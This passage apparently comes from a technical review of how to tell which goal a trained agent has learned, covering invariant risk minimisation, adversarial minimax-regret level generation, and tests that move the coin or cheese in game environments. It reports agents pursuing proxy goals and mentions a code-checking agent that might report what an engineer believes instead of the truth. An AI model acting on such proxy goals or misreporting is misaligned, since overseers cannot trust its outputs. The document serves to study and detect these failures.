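Even when there are enough environments, a proxy can pass the invariance test by coincidence. Gu and colleagues give an example in which $Y$ has variance 1, its cause $X_1$ accounts for half of that variance, and its effect $X_2$ is $sY$ plus noise of variance 1. The best multiplier for predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ is $s/(s^2+1)$. This is 0.4 both when $s$ is 0.5 and when it is 2, so $X_2$ passes the test if the two environments have those values. The total squared error is 1.0 whether the learner uses $X_1$ or $X_2$, so comparing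 accuracy does not identify the cause either. $X_2$ would fail the test if there were a third environment with $s = 1$, where the best multiplier is 0.5.

Rosenfeld and colleagues reach a more pessimistic result for neural networks, which are not restricted to linear combinations. They construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on examples close to the training data, and on any other example does whatever ordinary training would have taught it. With 100 spurious dimensions, each with noise of variance 1, a training example typically lies about 10 units from the average for its label and environment, and the predictor uses only invariant features within about 14 units of one of these averages.

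By their bound, fewer than 4 in a million training examples lie outside the familiar region, so the penalty is almost zero. But in an environment different enough from the training ones, nearly every example lies outside it. If the spurious features there point strongly enough in the wrong direction, the predictor is wrong at least about 97% of the time. Such an agent would get the coin in any level resembling its training levels and run to the wall in other levels.

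This result shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training will find it. So a good score on the IRMv1 objective cannot establish that a network uses invariant features in unfamiliar situations. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that ordinary training could be expected to work just as well if the training environments covered every kind of situation in which the predictor might be used.

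### The difficulty of the search

Even if the environments differ enough for only one set of features to be right, finding that set may take too long. Gu and colleagues proved that the search is NP-hard even if the researcher knows the exact correlations in two environments, so more data would not remove the difficulty. Their proof also applies when the right answer is unique, and when every wrong answer varies a great deal between environments.

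The proof converts logic puzzles into invariance problems. Each puzzle lists conditions on true-or-false variables, and the solver has to decide whether any assignment meets them all. A fast general method for finding invariant predictors would therefore solve these puzzles quickly.

This is a worst-case result, and many real problems may be easier. Gu and colleagues propose a method that penalizes the learner for each variable it uses, with a larger penalty if including that variable could make the best predictions vary more between environments. The method finds the right variables with a reasonable amount of computation if the variables are related in a simple enough way. Increasing the penalties moves the learner gradually from the predictor that is most accurate in training towards the invariant one. IRMv1 avoids an explicit search by adjusting a network in small steps, but it has no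 comparable guarantee.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) compared IRMv1 with ordinary training on four image datasets, using the same large network for each. Two of the datasets have artificial colours that predict the label in training but not in the test. The other two contain images of ordinary objects in different styles (PACS) or from different collections (VLCS).

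| Dataset | Ordinary training | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 30.9% | 64.7% |
| Coloured FashionMNIST | 28.4% | 74.3% |
| PACS | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| VLCS | 57.7% | 58.4% |

IRMv1 was much more accurate when the experimenters had added one strong spurious cue and varied its reliability between environments. On the other two datasets, it made little difference. Yoshida and Slavakis also cite a 2020 comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, which found that such methods often fail to beat well-tuned ordinary training.

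One reason may be that real environments are too similar. In a simulation with five invariant and five spurious features, Yoshida and Slavakis trained IRMv1 on pairs of environments that they made progressively more alike. The average squared weight on the spurious features, which should have been zero, rose from 0.205 to 0.464 and then to 0.686. This fits Zhou and colleagues' 2026 result that invariant features cannot be identified when the spurious relations stop varying.

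Another difficulty is that a large network can have a small penalty just by fitting its training data almost perfectly, even if it uses proxies to do so. Yoshida and Slavakis prove that if the total training error is at most $\delta$, the penalty in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how quickly the slope of the error can change. Because of this limit, and because the error can't fall below zero, the slope can't be steep when the error is close to zero.

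A proposed modification to the penalty also discourages differences in the penalty between environments. It raised accuracy on Coloured MNIST from 64.7% to 68.1%, and average accuracy on the four datasets from 68.2% to 69.3%.

### Learning the reward that demonstrators share

Ovinnikov and colleagues applied IRMv1 directly to goals. They treated each demonstrator, or group of similar demonstrators, as an environment and looked for the reward that demonstrators with different preferences share.

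Their basic model assumes that a demonstrator is exponentially more likely to take a path with a higher total reward. A neural network assigns features $\varphi$ to each path $\xi$, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features. Written as a quantity to minimise, the objective is

$$\sum_{e} \left[ -\sum_{\xi \in D_e} \log p(\xi) \;+\; \lambda \left\| \mathbb{E}_{D_e}[\varphi(\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[\varphi(\xi)] \right\|^2 \right]$$

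$D_e$ is the set of paths recorded from group $e$, and $p$ is the model's probability for each path. The first term is small if the reward function makes the recorded paths likely. The second is the IRMv1 penalty, which for this model is the squared difference between a group's average features and the averages the model predicts.

Suppose three groups walk to the same corner, each by a different route. A feature that marks the upper route averages 1 in one group and 0 in the other two. The model has to predict a single average $q$ for all three, so the penalty is at least 2/3, the minimum of $(1-q)^2 + 2q^2$. A feature that marks arrival at the corner averages 1 in every group, so the model can match it with no penalty. The learner can therefore reduce the penalty by dropping features that distinguish the routes, while keeping those that mark the destination.

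Ovinnikov and colleagues tested this in a grid world with three routes and very unequal numbers of demonstrations across them. They judged the results by comparing maps of the recovered rewards. Without the penalty, the reward followed the particular demonstrations too closely. Adding the penalty made the reward reflect all three routes, and increasing $\lambda$ improved it further.

They also used five simulated walking robots. The learner trains a *discriminator*, a network trained to distinguish the demonstrators' steps from the current policy's, and uses its output as the reward. The invariance penalty applies to this discriminator. To test the recovered reward, the researchers changed the robot's body mass, trained a new policy from scratch on that reward, and scored it by the true reward. They compared the invariance penalty with no penalty and with a standard penalty that makes the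 reward function smoother. The table shows the results for AIRL, one of three discriminator methods.

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty | Demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 | 3,168 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 | 3,565 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 | 3,120 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 | 4,341 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 | 4,774 |

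Across all three methods, the invariance penalty had the highest average in 14 of 15 comparisons, but results varied widely between runs and some differences were small. For the walker, hopper and half-cheetah in the table, most of the improvement came from the smoothness penalty, which uses no information about environments.

The differences among the robot demonstrators also came from random noise, added to a trained policy's actions with a 30% chance at each step, rather than from different preferences. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can help a reward function keep working when the robot's body changes, but it provides less evidence about whether the penalty can separate a shared goal from individual tastes.

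The method can reduce reliance on features that vary between demonstrators, but not on proxies they have in common. If all the demonstrators collect coins that lie beside a wall, a feature for the coin and a feature for the wall each have the same average in every group, so the penalty does not distinguish between them. The same applies to a habit that every demonstrator shares, such as a detour they all learned from the same teacher.

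### Signs that the penalty is not working

One warning sign is that the method succeeds only when its designers choose the penalty's weight by looking at the test environment. Kamath and colleagues point out that the original IRM experiments chose their settings this way. Ovinnikov and colleagues also selected the weight for each robot from results on the altered robots, and they call the weight's dependence on the data and environment the method's main limitation. Designers cannot choose the weight this way if the reward function will be used in an unknown environment.

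An earlier experiment shows how much the choice of penalty weight can matter. In *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) added the IRMv1 penalty to methods for imitating demonstrators. They tried four weights in each of eight set-ups of a simple navigation task and described the effect as consistently positive, but in their results table the penalty beat no penalty in 16 of the 32 comparisons. The best of the four weights beat no penalty in seven of the eight set-ups. If the penalty had no effect, the best of four weights would still beat no penalty by chance about 80% of the time, or in 6.4 of eight set-ups on average.

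*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) avoided using the test environment by choosing among four weights with a held-out fifth of the data from the training environments. This is fairer, but a proxy that works in training also works on held-out data from the same environments. In the two-feature example, the predictor that uses colour has errors of 0.15 and 0.17 in the training environments, compared with 0.18 for the invariant predictor, so this procedure would favour the wrong one. Holding out a whole environment is better only if the proxy behaves differently there.

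The very particular settings used with IRMv1 are another reason for caution. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) describes a set-up in which the IRMv1 penalty has a weight of 91,257 and takes effect only after 190 training steps. Huh and Baidya explain that this kind of penalty enforces a constraint exactly only as its weight grows without limit, which makes training slow and unstable.

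A penalty close to zero does not show that training has succeeded. In Yoshida and Slavakis's experiments on Coloured MNIST, IRMv1's penalty approached zero over the last 50 passes through the data, but it did worse on the test data than their modified versions, whose penalties stayed higher. A more direct check is to change only the suspected proxy, such as the colour of an image or the position of a wall, and measure how much the output changes. If the output becomes more sensitive to the proxy as the penalty's weight increases, the learner may have found a predictor like the one in Kamath and colleagues' example.

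## Building environments in which the candidate goals come apart

Changing only a suspected proxy, such as the position of a wall, can show whether a learner relies on it. The same idea works for whole goals. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every existing environment, a tester can build a new one in which they lead to different behaviour, and watch what the agent does. The procedure has five steps:

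1. List the candidate goals, including the intended one and any proxy that would have led to the same behaviour in training.
2. Find situations in which the candidates recommend different actions.
3. Check that the agent is still competent in those situations.
4. Record what the agent does, over enough runs to allow for mistakes.
5. Drop the candidates that predicted something else, add any that the behaviour suggests, and start again.

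In a small environment, a tester can carry out the second step by calculating the best policy for each candidate goal in each available level, then picking the level where the policies differ most. Amin and Singh's greedy method for choosing environments is a more exact version of this. Levels where the candidates lead to different places are best, because an agent that makes mistakes may take an odd route to the right place.

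The third step matters because an agent that is lost or stuck reveals little about its goal. Langosco and colleagues tested a formal version of this check in a 20-by-20 grid. They wrote rules to generate four kinds of path, then calculated how likely each was to come from a goal-seeking agent rather than a "device" that optimises nothing.

| Path | Probability that it came from an agent |
|---|---|
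| Goes straight to the goal in its usual place | 0.9999 |
| Goes straight to the usual place after the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from a new starting point unless it meets the familiar route | 0.07 |
| Goes straight to the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |

The calculation separated the wrong goal (second row) from the lack of ability (third row). But the paths came from simple rules rather than trained agents, and the list of possible goals contained only the squares of the grid and the moving goal. Langosco and colleagues say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

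Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a simpler check on their simulated mice. They measured how well each agent did in ordinary levels, then scored it in the new levels on both the intended goal and the proxy. An agent that rarely reaches the cheese but often reaches the corner can clearly find its way around the maze. The check works only if the tester has already guessed the proxy.

### Moving the coin, the cheese and the keys

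In 2022, Langosco and colleagues applied the procedure to four games. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels of each game and then changed one feature of the levels.

| Game | Training levels | New levels | What the agent pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | The right-hand end |
| First maze | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | The upper right corner |
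| Second maze | Yellow diagonal line in a random place | Yellow gem and red diagonal line | Usually the yellow gem |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | All the keys, before the last chest |

The second maze differs from the others because the line's position varied in training. The agent could not learn to go to a particular place, so the new levels tested only whether it was following colour or shape. Its training did not determine which of these was correct, so its preference for yellow counts as goal misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted it to collect lines.

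Behavior in the keys-and-chests game is harder to interpret. An agent that wants only to open chests may still pick up a spare key on its way, or make a short detour to collect two keys at once. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who built their own version of the game, therefore describe its levels as only approximately separating the two goals. In their test levels, which had ten keys and three chests, they considered an agent to be overvaluing keys if it carried more than three.

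To find out how much variation would prevent the failure in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, randomizing the coin's position in a different proportion of levels for each. They measured failures of ability by how often the agent died or got stuck in ordinary levels, and failures of goal by how often it reached the end without the coin in levels where the coin was placed randomly. The large improvement at 2% was in failures of goal, which became rarer still as the proportion increased.

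An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers also estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Even the agent that had never encountered a moved coin in training missed it less often than this estimate. The coin may therefore have slightly influenced that agent's behaviour, although the agent generally ran straight past it.

The levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall then favoured "move right" over "reach the wall", but they did not rule out other goals. For example, an agent trying to get as far as possible from its starting point would also have carried on through the wall.

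To test the critic, the researchers instead compared its estimates of future reward for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. By varying the stage and the coin separately, they could measure the effect of each without waiting for the agent to choose between the coin and the end of the level.

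### Letting an adversary choose the levels

A person can build levels to rule out a particular proxy only after thinking of it. The high-regret training that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied automates the search. Its ideal form is *minimax regret* training, in which a second program, the *adversary*, picks the levels for the agent to train on. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is

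$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the discounted reward that the policy can expect in that level, according to the intended goal. The aim of training is to find a policy that achieves

$$\min_{\pi}\, \max_{\Lambda}\, G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

where $\Lambda$ is a mixture of levels and $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average regret in that mixture.

If the coin is away from the wall in only 1% of levels, standard training may produce an agent that always runs to the wall, because its average loss is small. An adversary that can choose the mixture of levels will use only those where the coin has moved, and there the agent loses the full value of the coin unless it runs into the coin by accident.

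If the adversary picked the levels where the agent gets the lowest score, it could pick levels that nobody can solve, such as one with the coin sealed behind a wall. Every policy scores zero there, so the agent would have nothing to learn. An unsolvable level has no regret, because the best possible score is also zero. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training on the lowest scores, the agents did not become competent in any levels.

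Their main theorem is that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible has an average score within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in any mixture of the available levels. The theorem assumes that the policy can see the whole level, so some policy acts optimally in every level and has no regret. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and such a policy's worst-case regret is at most $\varepsilon$. Its average regret in any mixture can't be higher than its regret in the worst level, so that is also at most $\varepsilon$. Conversely, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best score in every mixture has a worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$.

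The theorem assumes that the adversary always finds the worst mixture. If the adversary's mixture may fall short of the worst by $\eta$, the agent may lose up to $\varepsilon + \eta$. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole level, which can matter more. For example, two levels might look identical but have the coin behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. If the agent can open only one door, the best it can do is choose at random, with a regret of 0.5 in each level. A policy can then achieve the smallest possible worst-case regret even if it also has a regret of 0.5 in levels where the coin is visible.

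The theorem also concerns the agent's score, not directly its goal. An agent could pursue a proxy and still have no regret if doing so never lowered its score in any level the adversary could choose.

### How well the adversary works in practice

In practice, an adversary has to search for levels where the agent has high regret. The simpler of the study's two methods keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It samples new levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret in each, and stores those with the highest estimates for further training. The other method also makes random changes to stored levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position, and checks whether the new versions have high regret.

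The researchers varied the proportion of separating levels (those in which pursuing the proxy reduces the agent's reward) from one in ten to one in 100,000. At the lowest proportion, standard training in the cheese mazes would include only about 16 such levels among more than 1.5 million. Once the level-editing method found a separating level, it could make many similar copies. When the researchers also gave this method the exact best score for each level, the agent largely behaved as intended in all three games, even at one in 100,000.

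Results were worse when the program had to estimate the best possible score, for which it used the highest score any version of the agent had achieved in that level so far. Suppose a level has three chests that an ideal agent could open, but the agent in training has spent so long collecting keys that it has never opened more than one. The estimated best score is then one chest, so the agent seems to have no regret and the adversary has no reason to keep the level.

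Something like this seems to have happened in the keys-and-chests game, where chests are scarce in separating levels and an agent rarely gets a high score by chance. The editing method with estimated regrets did worse there than standard training. Even in this small game, calculating the best score exactly meant comparing 21,600 possible orders of collection for each level, and few real tasks allow an exact calculation.

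For each training set-up in the corner maze, the researchers tested one trained agent in 122 levels that were identical except for the position of the cheese. Even when training had appeared successful, some agents succeeded with the cheese in most positions but failed with it in a few. An average over randomly generated levels would have hidden these failures.

The method does not require anyone to name the proxy in advance, but it needs a correct measure of the intended reward in the levels where the proxy and the intended goal differ. This is easy to provide for cheese in a maze. It is much harder in the code-checking example from Friedl and colleagues, where the agent's goal could be to report whether code is correct or to report what an engineer would think. These goals differ only when the engineer misses a fault, so an adversary that relied on the engineer's labels would calculate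 regret by the wrong standard in those cases. A developer could plant faults and keep a record of them, but the agent would then train only on the kinds of fault that the developer knew how to plant.

To find out which goal an existing agent has, a researcher can work out what the agent would do in the new levels under each candidate goal, then observe what it does. The new levels need a reward only for the training question.

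The adversary must also be able to produce the separating levels. In the main experiments, its edits never moved the cheese out of the corner. When a further experiment let the edits place the cheese anywhere, training worked even when the original levels contained no separating ones. But this still depended on someone having already chosen the cheese's position as something that could vary.

### Generating candidate goals and asking a person

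Another approach is to have a program propose the candidate goals and a person choose between them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this in *CoinRun* with ACE, a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI. ACE first learned from rewarded and unrewarded situations in the original coin levels. It then explored, moving mainly to the right, 50 levels with the coin in a random place, and received no information about rewards in them.

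It used this to produce two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. Both fit the rewards in the original levels. A person could choose between them by looking at two images, each showing a situation that one of the functions scored highly. The agent then trained in the new levels with the chosen function as its reward. The researchers also trained a "prudent" agent, which maximised the average of the two functions without a person choosing between them. They tested all the agents in 50,000 other levels with randomly placed coins.

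| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right, with or without a jump | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Average of the two reward functions | 65.4% |
| Reward function chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The standard agent (second row) got the coin in 59.1% of levels, but comparison with the first row shows that most of those coins were simply in its way. Its small advantage over random moves could come from avoiding monsters and pits rather than from an interest in coins. Individual runs support this explanation. In one, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it, while the ACE agent turned back to get the coin in the same situation.

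Armstrong and colleagues do not describe in detail how ACE finds its two functions, which makes the result hard to check or extend. They place it among *diversification* methods, which train several models to fit the same data in different ways. One such method trains a single model with several outputs. Each output must fit the labelled training data, and the method penalises outputs that give similar information about new, unlabelled data. In the coin game, this would encourage one output to follow the coin and another to follow the end of the level, because these agree in the original levels and differ in the new ones.

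A person may need to answer only a few questions to pick out the intended reward function. Choosing between two functions takes one yes-or-no answer, and choosing among eight takes three. But the person has to recognise what each function rewards. An image of a coin beside the end wall, for example, wouldn't show whether a function rewards reaching the coin or reaching the wall. The person must also be free to reject every option, since a forced choice between two wrong goals will produce a wrong goal.

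### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Testers can't build levels for every conceivable goal, so it helps to know which goals a learner is likely to acquire. Brown and Young looked for patterns in how training history shaped their agents' preferences. Of their first 108 agents, 12 had trained to reach one object and 96 to reach two in turn. For a second set of 190 agents, the training mazes also contained objects that earned no reward.

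The test mazes covered every pair from 24 objects, made from four colours and six shapes, including a colour and two shapes that had never been goals in training. Each agent made 100 runs with each pair. For example, if an agent has trained on red crosses, a maze with a red ring and a blue cross shows whether it follows colour or shape.

How noticeable a feature was to the learner had the strongest influence, with the cross shape having the greatest effect and the colour black the least. Training history also had an effect. When both training goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more than when only the second goal had it, and they valued the second goal's new feature less than when the goals shared nothing.

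Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model, which they call *latent policy gradients*. Each feature has a value, and the value of an object is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises its value towards a target $T$. In the simplest version, if the object is currently worth $V$, the value of each of its features rises by

$$\Delta v_i = \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}\,(T - V)$$

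where $s_i$ measures how noticeable feature $i$ is, and the sum covers the features of that object.

Suppose shapes have a noticeability of 2, colours have a noticeability of 1, and the target is 5. A shape then receives four fifths of each increase and a colour one fifth. The table shows an agent that trains first on a red cross and then on a red ring.

| | After training on the red cross | After training on the red ring |
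|---|---|---|
| Value of red | 1 | 1.8 |
| Value of cross | 4 | 4 |
| Value of ring | 0 | 3.2 |
| Total for the red cross | 5 | 5.8 |
| Total for the red ring | 1 | 5 |

Red gains value because both goals share it. The ring reaches a value of only 3.2, but it would have reached 4 if the agent had trained only on the red ring. The red cross ends up worth more than the red ring, so the model predicts that an agent offered both would choose its old goal about 69% of the time. A tester who listed only the most recent goal would miss this preference.

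The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, and it predicted their choices better than each of four variants, including one that considered only the last stage of training. Another variant, which ignored the order of the stages, came close to the full model, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents. When the researchers fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it could still predict the preferences of agents with two.

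These results come from one kind of neural network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each history. The preferences may not carry over to other learners. The agents in Langosco and colleagues' second maze, for instance, favoured colour. But after trying a sample of training histories on a new kind of agent, a tester could use the method to help decide which candidate goals to rank highest.

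### Language-model agents

Arghal and colleagues tested a language model in a grid with a useless key, a setup that resembles the keys and chests. In a companion version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal square, so the model had to fetch the key, and it succeeded every time.

The version with the door tests the model's ability. Since the model can find the key, use it and reach the goal, its occasional detours to the useless key are unlikely to come from a general difficulty with navigation. They could come from an attraction to keys, or from a belief that a key must be there for a reason. A tester could separate these by telling the model that the grid has no doors. If the belief caused the detours, they should become rarer.

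The language model received its goal in an instruction, whereas the keys-and-chests agent in Langosco and colleagues' experiment acquired its goal through rewards in training. The detours therefore show that something besides the instruction can influence the model's moves, but they don't show which goals training has given the model.

Researchers can also look for candidate goals inside a model. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers read out a language model's current sub-goal from its internal activity, then intervened on that activity. Another language model judged whether the readouts, and the text produced after an intervention, matched the target sub-goal. Such readouts might suggest goals a tester would not have thought of, but in these experiments the researchers prepared the sub-tasks in advance, so they knew which sub-goals they were looking for.

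### Goals that nobody can express

All these methods can separate two goals only if the goals lead to different behaviour in some available environment. People who list candidates by hand can test only the goals they think of. The adversary doesn't need a list, but it can use only the levels that its generator and its edits can produce. ACE needed levels in which the coin had moved, and the researchers supplied them. Brown and Young's mazes could reveal a preference for any combination of the colours and shapes they contained, but not for large objects over small ones.

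In a cheese maze, for example, the level generator might put the cheese anywhere but always draw it in yellow. An adversary could then search every possible level without finding one that separates "get the cheese" from "get the yellow thing". The agent would have no regret with either goal until someone added a white cheese or a yellow flower to the generator.

A wider generator reduces this problem, but if it can vary colours, sizes, sounds and the laws of motion, most of its levels will be irrelevant to any particular pair of goals, and the adversary will need longer to find the useful ones. Some levels may also be so strange that the intended goal has no clear meaning in them. For example, someone who wants a robot to fetch parcels may not have decided whether an empty box counts, in which case more testing can't reveal the right answer.

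### A plan for the coin agent

Suppose a designer has retrained the coin agent with the coin in a random place in 2% of levels, and a tester wants to know which goal it now has. The tester begins with two candidates, the coin and the wall, and first builds levels where the agent starts in the middle, with the coin to the left and the wall at the right-hand end.

The agent has spent most of its training running to the right, so the tester first checks that it can move left. They build a few ordinary levels in which the only route to the right-hand end doubles back. If the agent completes these levels but fails to fetch the coin on the left, lack of ability is unlikely to be the reason.

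The table shows what the two original candidates predict, along with two others that the tester might add later.

| Candidate goal | Coin on the left, wall on the right | Same, with a yellow gem on the left, closer than the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes left | Coin first |
| Reach the wall | Goes right | Neither |
| Move right | Goes right | Neither |
| Get any yellow object | Goes left | Gem first |

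Suppose the agent goes left in all five levels. If it follows its goal 95% of the time and the levels are independent, this favours the coin over the wall as the goal by $19^5$, or about 2.5 million to 1. More levels of the same kind would add little. These levels do not exclude "get any yellow object", because an agent with that goal would also go left. If the agent had gone right, the wall and "move right" would have remained as candidates, and the tester could have separated them with a wall that the agent can pass through.

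The next levels include a yellow gem that gives no reward. The coin and the gem lie at the ends of two paths, one upper and one lower. The tester swaps the objects in half of the levels so that a preference for a path is not mistaken for a preference for an object. The tester also places the coin alone at the end of each path in turn to check that the agent can reach both places.

Suppose the agent goes to the gem first in 11 levels out of 20. If it makes mistakes 5% of the time, we would expect it to do this about once if it were seeking the coin, and about 19 times if it were seeking the nearest yellow object. Under either goal, the probability of this result is less than one in a million, so the list of candidate goals must be incomplete.

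Sorting the runs by path then shows that the agent took the upper path 19 times, whichever object was there. It may want any yellow object and prefer to look for one on the upper path, or it may want the coin and have a habit of going up first. The tester therefore puts the coin and the gem at the same height and the same distance on either side of the start, and swaps their sides in half of the levels. An agent that wants the coin should go to it nearly every time, while one that wants any yellow object should take the gem first about as often as the coin, or always go to the same side.
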